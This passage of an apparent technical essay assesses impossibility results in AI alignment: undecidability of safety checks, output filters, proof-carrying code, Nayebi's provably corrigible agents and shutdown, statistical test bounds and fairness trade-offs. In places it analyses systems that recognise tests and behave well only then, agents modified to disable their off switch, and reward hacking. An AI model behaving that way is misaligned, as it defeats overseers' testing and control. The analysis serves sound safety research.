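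Agents need such a limit even if the model inside them always stops, because they call the model repeatedly. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system to stop. They also describe a utility function in which the penalty for running eventually exceeds any possible reward. This gives an agent a reason to stop but doesn't force it to, so the counter is the stronger safeguard.

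Melo and colleagues' most practical proposal is to filter the model's outputs instead of checking the model. The filter applies the judge to each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. The combined system satisfies the judge by construction, provided the judge always halts. The weakness of this approach is the judge, which they acknowledge is difficult to define. If the judge approves any payment below $1,000, for example, an agent can still make a hundred payments of $999. A judge that sees the whole history could catch this, but would be harder to write.

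Alfonseca and colleagues rejected domain restriction for superintelligence, because a machine that solves the world's hardest problems would need to run arbitrary programs and take in the state of the world. But an operator can sometimes constrain a program without predicting what it will do. For example, an operator can prevent a program from deleting files by running it without permission to delete them. This works only for harms that a computer can recognise or block, which excludes many of the harms people worry about most.

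### One finite system or all of them

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that finite systems that always stop don't resolve the difficulty. One reason is that, for some specifications, deciding whether even one finite system complies is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Most computer scientists believe no efficient general method exists for such problems.

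Gumbau Mezquita compares this to chess, which is finite but has around 10^44 positions, far too many to examine. The comparison also shows the argument's limits, because a player can often prove that a particular position leads to checkmate in three moves without knowing how to evaluate every other position. Likewise, a developer can choose a design and a specification that are easy to check together.

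The other reason is a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. No algorithm can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. Such statements describe objects and the relations between them. To prove the theorem, we take any program and write a statement that describes a record of its run as a grid, with one row for each step and a final row in which the program has stopped. A finite grid can match this description if and only if the program stops. The opposite statement, "no such grid exists", is therefore true in all finite structures if and only if the program never stops, so an algorithm that could decide whether it is true would solve the halting problem.

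Gumbau Mezquita concludes from Trakhtenbrot's theorem that nobody can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. But the theorem rules out only a single procedure that settles every statement. People routinely prove particular statements about infinitely many finite cases. For example, a programmer can prove by induction that a sorting program works on lists of every length.

A developer usually needs a proof about one system, and such proofs exist for real software. According to the website of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, Amazon Web Services used Lean to verify Cedar, its language for writing access rules. Engineers modeled Cedar in Lean, proved security properties of the model, and then ran the model and the production code on the same inputs to check that they agreed. The proof covers only the model, so confidence in the production code still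 depends partly on tests.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita answers that an advanced AI wouldn't remain one system. The paper represents self-modification as an update rule that turns each program into its next version. It proves that, for certain update rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof uses Rice's theorem again, because keeping the same status after an update is itself a property of a program's behaviour. The paper's result assumes that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never produces output counts as unsafe and remains so after the update.

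Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, but the paper's own example shows that this doesn't follow. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every question, and the update keeps its answer to one question but makes it run forever on all the others. Anyone who knows that the current version is safe can therefore predict that the next one won't be. However, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary current version is safe.

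A system can also keep changing and remain provably safe in some respect. Suppose a chatbot learns new answers every day, but a fixed final step cuts every answer to at most 100 words and no update can alter that step. No future version will give a longer answer, even if its behaviour never stabilises. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem doesn't apply to sufficiently restricted update rules, though the restrictions remove some capacity for self-improvement.

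The reply is much stronger when updates can contain arbitrary code. Suppose today's version of a system only stores a program somebody sends it, and tomorrow's version runs that program without restrictions. Today's version is safe, but a checker that had to predict tomorrow's behaviour for every possible program would face the halting problem again. A system that writes its own successors creates a similar difficulty, because the developer can't prove anything about code that doesn't exist yet.

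One solution is to require a proof of safety with every update, an approach called proof-carrying code. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard. The system would have to discard any update it can't prove safe, even a useful one. It would also have to keep running the old version until the check is complete, because otherwise it would be running a new version that nobody yet knows is safe.

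Gumbau Mezquita also argues that only a general AI could verify a general AI, so every supervisor would need its own supervisor, without end. This is a reasonable worry if the supervisor has to work out for itself how the system will behave. But if the system has to supply a proof, a small program can check it without modifying itself or being as capable as the system.

### Corrigible agents

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to make safety follow from the agent's objective. A corrigible agent does what Thornley's shutdown problem asks, neither resisting nor seeking shutdown, and builds only successors that do the same. Nayebi's agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores. The weights here are an illustration:

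| Score | What it rewards | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for approval before acting | −1 to 1 | 40 |
| Switch access | Keeping the off switch available | −1 to 0 | 20 |
| Truthfulness | Making only true statements | −1 to 1 | 10 |
| Low impact | Keeping other options open | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| Task | Doing the job well | −1 to 1 | 1 |

This agent loses 80 points if it acts without approval, and the other four scores together can't make up more than 47, so it will always wait for approval. The argument depends on a limit to the task score. If finishing the job could earn 1,000 points, the agent might act without asking.

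Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, an agent that maximises this sum is corrigible if the gaps between the weights are large enough. Thornley's shutdown theorems don't rule this out, because the objective rewards deference. But the agent asks for approval before every action, so someone who supervises a thousand-step task would have to respond a thousand times and notice when an action is harmful.

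The guarantee also tolerates small errors. Suppose the agent plans perfectly, every irreversible action gets the lowest possible low-impact score, and the learned total is always within 0.01 of the intended one. With the weights in the table, the probability of a violation is then at most 1.7%. But the 0.01 bound must also hold in situations that never came up in training, where learned scores are least reliable.

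The theorem for many decisions has a more restrictive condition. It uses a discount factor γ, which means a reward one step later counts for γ times as much as a reward now. Every safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights (with the task's weight multiplied by its maximum score). The smallest margin is always less than the low-impact weight, and the sum is always more than 4.5 times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 0.1. Developers often use values such as 0.99. Increasing the weights doesn't help, because it increases the sum along with the margins.

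The bound on errors also grows quickly with the number of decisions. For γ below 0.1, it includes a factor of more than a billion after ten rounds. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing about an agent that plans far ahead, although such an agent might still be corrigible in practice.

#### Checking for a limited time

Nayebi also considers agents that an attacker has modified. Such an agent could do nothing but run an arbitrary program, then disable its off switch if the program ever stops. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop, so none can decide for every such agent whether it will ever misbehave. If we care only about the next thousand steps and nothing is random, we can find out by simulating them.

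Randomness makes a system's behaviour harder to check, even over a limited number of steps. Nayebi states that an efficient randomised algorithm can decide whether the probability of misbehaviour within those steps is exactly zero. This claim seems too strong. An agent could set each variable in a logical formula by tossing a coin, then disable its off switch if the results make the formula true. Its probability of misbehaving is zero exactly when no combination of results makes the formula true, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can always decide that. With 50 variables and only one combination that makes the formula true, the agent misbehaves about once in 10^15 runs, so ordinary simulation would almost certainly miss it.

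Repeated simulation can still show that misbehaviour is unlikely.

### What a clean test record shows

The 3/n rule for random tests comes from a short calculation. A system that fails each independent test with probability p passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. For 3,000 tests, the limit is 0.1%. The 95% confidence means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. It doesn't mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

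The difference matters if a company tests many versions and releases one that passes. Suppose 20 versions all have a failure rate of 0.1%. Each has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes, if the results are independent. The company should test the chosen version again on new questions.

Gumbau Mezquita describes a series of systems, each of which passes every question in the current test set and fails the next one. This is possible because the builder knows the tests in advance. If testers draw questions at random after the system is finished, nobody can design it around those questions, and the 3/n rule applies.

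The rule holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose a system fails on every request in a rare language and on nothing else, and those requests make up 0.1% of the test distribution. It has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. If the company then launches in a country where 10% of requests are in that language, the failure rate rises to 10%. If no input becomes more than k times as common as it was in testing, the upper limit on the failure rate after n passed tests is 3k/n. Here k is 100, so the limit is 10%. If some inputs never occurred in testing, as with a program that misbehaves only after a certain date, no finite k exists and the rule gives no guarantee.

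The rule also assumes that the system behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Suppose a system recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only a tenth of the tests then provide evidence about its normal behaviour, so the bound becomes about 30/n. If it recognises every test, even a billion successes provide no bound. To fix this, testers would have to make tests indistinguishable from real use, or find evidence that doesn't depend on behaviour in tests.

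### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics also has an undecidable problem, since no algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof. Mathematicians can still prove theorems because they need to prove only one statement at a time. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof, which is about 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's AI model Claude.

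*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled it, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the logic. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a further check of all 175,187 files. Rubinstein's draft explanation for human readers was 265 pages long on 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. People can therefore verify an AI's proof before anyone has fully explained it.

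AI can now find proofs that people had sought for more than a century. This weakens one common argument from Rice's theorem, because a proof about one program may still be possible even though no method works for every program. It also supports proof-carrying code, since comparatively simple programs checked the work of a much more capable system.

Proving that a neural network is aligned is different from proving the Riemann hypothesis, partly because nobody has a precise, expert-vetted statement of a property like "this chatbot never manipulates its users". The Riemann hypothesis already had such a statement in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. A checker can confirm that a proof matches its formal statement, but not that the statement captures what people care about.

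If a single unusual prompt makes a chatbot misbehave, there is no valid proof that it never misbehaves, however capable the prover. Developers could instead try to prove that failures are rare, but they would need a formal description of the prompts that users will send.

Even a true and precise statement about a network may have no proof of manageable length. Training doesn't arrange a network's billions of parameters so that people can reason about them. Retraining also changes the parameters, so a proof may have to be redone. Proofs are more realistic for the software around the network, such as a filter, a step counter or the rules that determine which files an agent may open.

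## How much a small tolerance buys

Accepting small errors removes some impossibility results completely. For example, the argument that safe policies have zero volume fails for any tolerance above zero. Other results still hold. A deterministic voting rule that isn't strategy-proof, for instance, isn't ε-strategy-proof for any useful ε either. Many results fall between these extremes, and the best-studied example is a theorem about fair predictions.

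### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because Black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend at similar rates.

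Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings can be true because the groups have different base rates. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The dispute involves three measures:

- *Precision* is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- *Miss rate* is the share of reoffenders whom the program rates low risk.
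- *False-positive rate* is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program rates high risk.

Take a group of n people with base rate p. It has pn reoffenders, and the program correctly rates (1 − miss rate) · pn of them high risk. For each correct high-risk rating, there are (1 − precision)/precision incorrect ones. Dividing the number of incorrect ratings by the (1 − p)n people who don't reoffend gives

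false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) · (1 − precision)/precision · (1 − miss rate).

Suppose a program that predicts reoffending has a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, it correctly flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 150 of the 500 others, or 30%. In the group with a base rate of 0.3, it correctly flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 90 of the 700 others, or about 13%. When base rates differ, no program can equalise precision, miss rate and the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged unless its precision is perfect or it catches no reoffenders.

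### Allowing small gaps

With the base rates in the COMPAS data and the same precision and miss rate, the false-positive rates would be 31% and 19%. But suppose each measure may differ by up to five percentage points between the groups. These invented figures then pass:

| | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 72.5% | 67.5% |
| Miss rate | 32.5% | 27.5% |
| False-positive rate | 26.6% | 22.3% |

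To find how common such solutions are, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, divided each measure into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's equation. As the permitted gap rose from 0 to 10 points, the number of combinations rose from 3,640 to 199,314. With no gap permitted, solutions existed only for equal base rates, but a permitted gap of 5 points allowed many solutions for base rates up to about 20 points apart.

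They also looked for solutions in five real data sets covering school exams, loans, diabetes, employment and similar outcomes. For each of 32 pairings of an outcome with an attribute such as sex or race, they checked whether some selection of people could meet all three fairness limits even though 30% of the selections were errors. In 29 of the 32 cases, at least one selection size worked. One failure was a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. A similar gap between racial groups in rates of long travel times caused less trouble because those base rates were closer to 50%.

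These experiments show that suitable selections exist, but a developer might not be able to find them, because the search used the true outcomes, which a real program has to predict. Some solutions are also unimpressive because they select so few people. In the diabetes data, the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, and solutions existed only for selections of 5% to 10% of people. A program that selects 5% misses about 94% of those at risk, so the miss rates for women and men can hardly differ.

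Bell and colleagues also give a formula for the share of possible error rates that are acceptable, but it replaces precision with accuracy, the share of all ratings that are correct. This requirement is much easier to meet. If the miss rate and the false-positive rate are both 20% in both groups, accuracy is 80% in both, whatever the base rates.

### Why the theorem allows this

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) reached an apparently more pessimistic conclusion about approximate fairness. It studied programs that give each person a probability of reoffending, and set three requirements for them. The probabilities must be calibrated within each group, reoffenders must have the same average probability in both groups, and so must non-reoffenders.

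Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x that of non-reoffenders. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p.

If x and y are the same for both groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives (p₁ − p₂)(y − x) = p₁ − p₂. Either the base rates are equal or y − x = 1, which requires perfect prediction.

Now suppose calibration is exact but the average scores may differ by up to ε between the groups. The same subtraction gives

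|p₁ − p₂| · (1 − (y − x)) ≤ ε,

where x and y are the averages for group 2. The tolerance therefore limits the base-rate gap multiplied by the shortfall from perfect prediction. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a more general bound of this kind. If a product is at most ε, at least one of its factors is at most √ε, and the square root of a small number is much larger than the number itself.

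Kleinberg and colleagues prove that programs that approximately meet all three demands must have either nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. Their tolerance ε is a proportion, and "nearly" means within

√ε · max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

With a tolerance of ε = 5%, the theorem permits base rates up to 32 points apart, however poor the predictions. Bell and colleagues describe gaps of 10 to 15 points as common, so their results don't conflict with the theorem. The tolerance would have to be 0.01% to force either the base rates to within one point of each other or reoffenders' average score to at least 0.99.

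The two papers also have different requirements, since precision concerns only people rated high risk, while calibration covers everyone. In the table with base rates of 51% and 39%, all three measures are within five points, but people rated low risk reoffend 32% of the time in one group and 18% of the time in the other. Smola and Smola show more generally that if the groups' data differ at all, a program can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another one.

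Removing the last part of a gap between groups can increase error the most. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) adjusts numerical predictions so that their distributions are similar across groups. In one simulation, removing almost half of the gap increased squared error only about a quarter as much as removing all of it. This makes sense because moving a prediction half as far from its best value adds a quarter as much squared error.

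### Agreement on many objectives

A tolerance helps less in the model of alignment in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026). In this model, N agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages about M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The agents may start with different beliefs about which state they are in. They succeed if, for each objective and each pair of agents, the two agents' expected scores are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

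Nayebi proves that in the worst case the agents must exchange at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits, even if they reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power. The tolerance appears only inside a logarithm. Loosening ε from 0.01 to 0.1 halves the bound, while cutting the list of objectives from 100 to 10 reduces it tenfold.

The bound can be small. With 100 objectives, ten agents and ε = 0.1, it is about 33,000 bits, or roughly four kilobytes, ignoring the constant factor. It becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is enormous, such as the roughly 10¹⁵ needed to have a separate objective for every combination of 50 yes-or-no facts.

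A stronger bound applies to a narrower class of methods, in which each bit of a message changes beliefs only gradually and the agents first construct a shared set of initial beliefs. They then need on the order of

M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε))

bits, where D is the number of possible states and ν measures how far apart their initial beliefs are. The term Dν doesn't depend on ε at all. With 20 yes-or-no facts there are about a million states, so if ν is 0.5 this term is about 500,000. Loosening ε from 0.0001 to 0.1 only reduces the other term from 13 to 3.

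Nayebi also gives algorithms that reach agreement. The agents repeatedly announce what they expect, or just whether it is high, medium or low, and revise their beliefs until they can construct a shared starting point. They then continue until they agree. This takes at most on the order of

M·N²·D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. The first term resembles the Dν bound, so the results match closely when the number of states dominates. Otherwise they can be very far apart. With 100 objectives, ten agents and ε = δ = 0.1, the second term is 10¹⁷. A looser tolerance helps this algorithm much more than the lower bound suggests, since a tenfold increase in ε makes the second term a hundred times smaller.

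Agents with limited computing power may take far longer. Nayebi calculates that for two such agents with one objective and ε = δ = 1/2, one method could need more steps than there are atoms in the universe. But this is an upper limit for that method, which imitates perfect reasoners, so a simpler one might be much faster.

Nayebi also describes a case where agents who learn by sampling need a number of samples that grows exponentially with D, and concludes that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces. The agents' initial beliefs differ by an exponentially small amount, such as the probability of one very rare event. This difference barely affects the expected value of anything scored from 0 to 1, so two agents with the same information would already agree within any ordinary ε. The example matters for safety only if the rare event is so bad that an ordinary tolerance is too loose.

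Nayebi advises agreeing on a short list of objectives and concentrating oversight on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. The corrigible agent's five scores are an attempt at such a list. A shorter list makes agreement easier, but people may disagree about what to leave out, and settling that is another social choice problem.

### The RLHF trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, claim that no RLHF system can have all of the following:

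- *Representativeness.* The system's estimate of how much people value its policy, on average across the population, is within ε of the truth.
- *Tractability.* The data and computation required grow only polynomially.
- *Robustness.* With probability at least 1 − δ over possible disturbances, such as attacks or changes in use, the policy's average value stays above a set minimum.

They state that representativeness and robustness together require on the order of

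κ · 2^d / (ε²nδ)

operations, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a context. If this is right, a tolerance helps but cannot solve the problem. Loosening ε from 0.01 to 0.1 and δ from 0.001 to 0.1 makes the bound 10,000 times smaller, but 14 extra context dimensions would more than cancel that.

The paper supports this bound with what it calls "complexity sketches" rather than a full proof, and there are reasons to doubt it. The formula divides by n, which the paper uses elsewhere for the size of the population, so serving more people would make the task easier, but the paper argues that it makes the task harder.

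The definitions are also easier to satisfy than the discussion around them suggests. If values run from 0 to 1, sampling about 18,000 people at random is enough to estimate a policy's average value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the population. But a policy can have a high average value while badly serving a minority, which is the problem Sahoo and colleagues describe. The robustness requirement covers randomly drawn disturbances, so about 3,000 tests without a failure would support a failure rate below 0.1%. Finding a policy that passes might still be hard, but the sketches don't show that it takes exponential time.

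The proposed remedies mostly restrict the domain instead of loosening ε or δ. A company could focus on about 30 values based on human rights instead of a million cultural preferences, or test 100 realistic scenarios instead of 2¹⁰⁰ possible contexts. Under the formula, removing one context dimension halves the work required, so restricting the domain helps much more than a modest tolerance. But the system then has no guarantee for the values and threats left out.

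### Advice that an attacker can read

The theorem by Mattsson and colleagues about public advice is only about whether each player can work out an exact best strategy, not how much doing so is worth. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the defender's best strategy guarantees her a certain average result whatever the attacker does, even if he has read the same advice.

One of their examples shows why the amounts matter. A defender divides guards between a left and a right gate, and an attacker strikes one gate with half the guards' total strength. The stronger side wins 1 and the other loses 1. A coin toss settles ties on the left, and the defender wins ties on the right. If the guards have strengths 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, she can split them evenly, with 6 at each gate. No known method can always tell efficiently whether an even split exists when there are many guards.

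If the defender can't find an even split of her strength, she can guarantee only an average of 0. If the AI shows her one, she can guarantee 1/3 by using it two thirds of the time and otherwise putting more strength on the left. The attacker should strike left two thirds of the time if an even split exists and half the time if it doesn't. Public advice reveals which case he is in, so it counts as harmful under the theorem. But without any advice, he can get within 1/9 of his best guaranteed result in either case by striking left five ninths of the time. If we accept helping the attacker by up to 1/9, the AI can advise the defender publicly in every game of this kind.

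In another of their games, allowing a tolerance doesn't help. A treasure is in one of two places, and each player searches one of them. If exactly one player finds it, that player gets 1, and otherwise each gets 1/2. Telling only the defender where it is raises her average from 1/2 to 3/4. Telling both players leaves it at 1/2, whether the information is exact, vague or slightly inaccurate, because the game is the same for both.

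Keeping some attackers from reading the advice helps. If vetting excludes 80% of them, the defender's average is 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.70, so she keeps most of the benefit of perfect secrecy. Mattsson and colleagues also mention encrypting the advice so that only the defender can read it, but whoever encrypts it must know which key is hers.

The trade-off can be worse when one side's gain isn't exactly the other's loss. In one of the paper's examples, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker can't tell which, he makes a minor attack and she gets 2. An AI that can prove she is strong will do so, because this deters him and gives her 3. But he then takes the AI's silence to mean that she is weak and launches a major attack, which gives her −10. Her average falls from 2 to −3.5, even though the AI always tries to help her. She would do better if the AI could commit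 in advance to revealing nothing.
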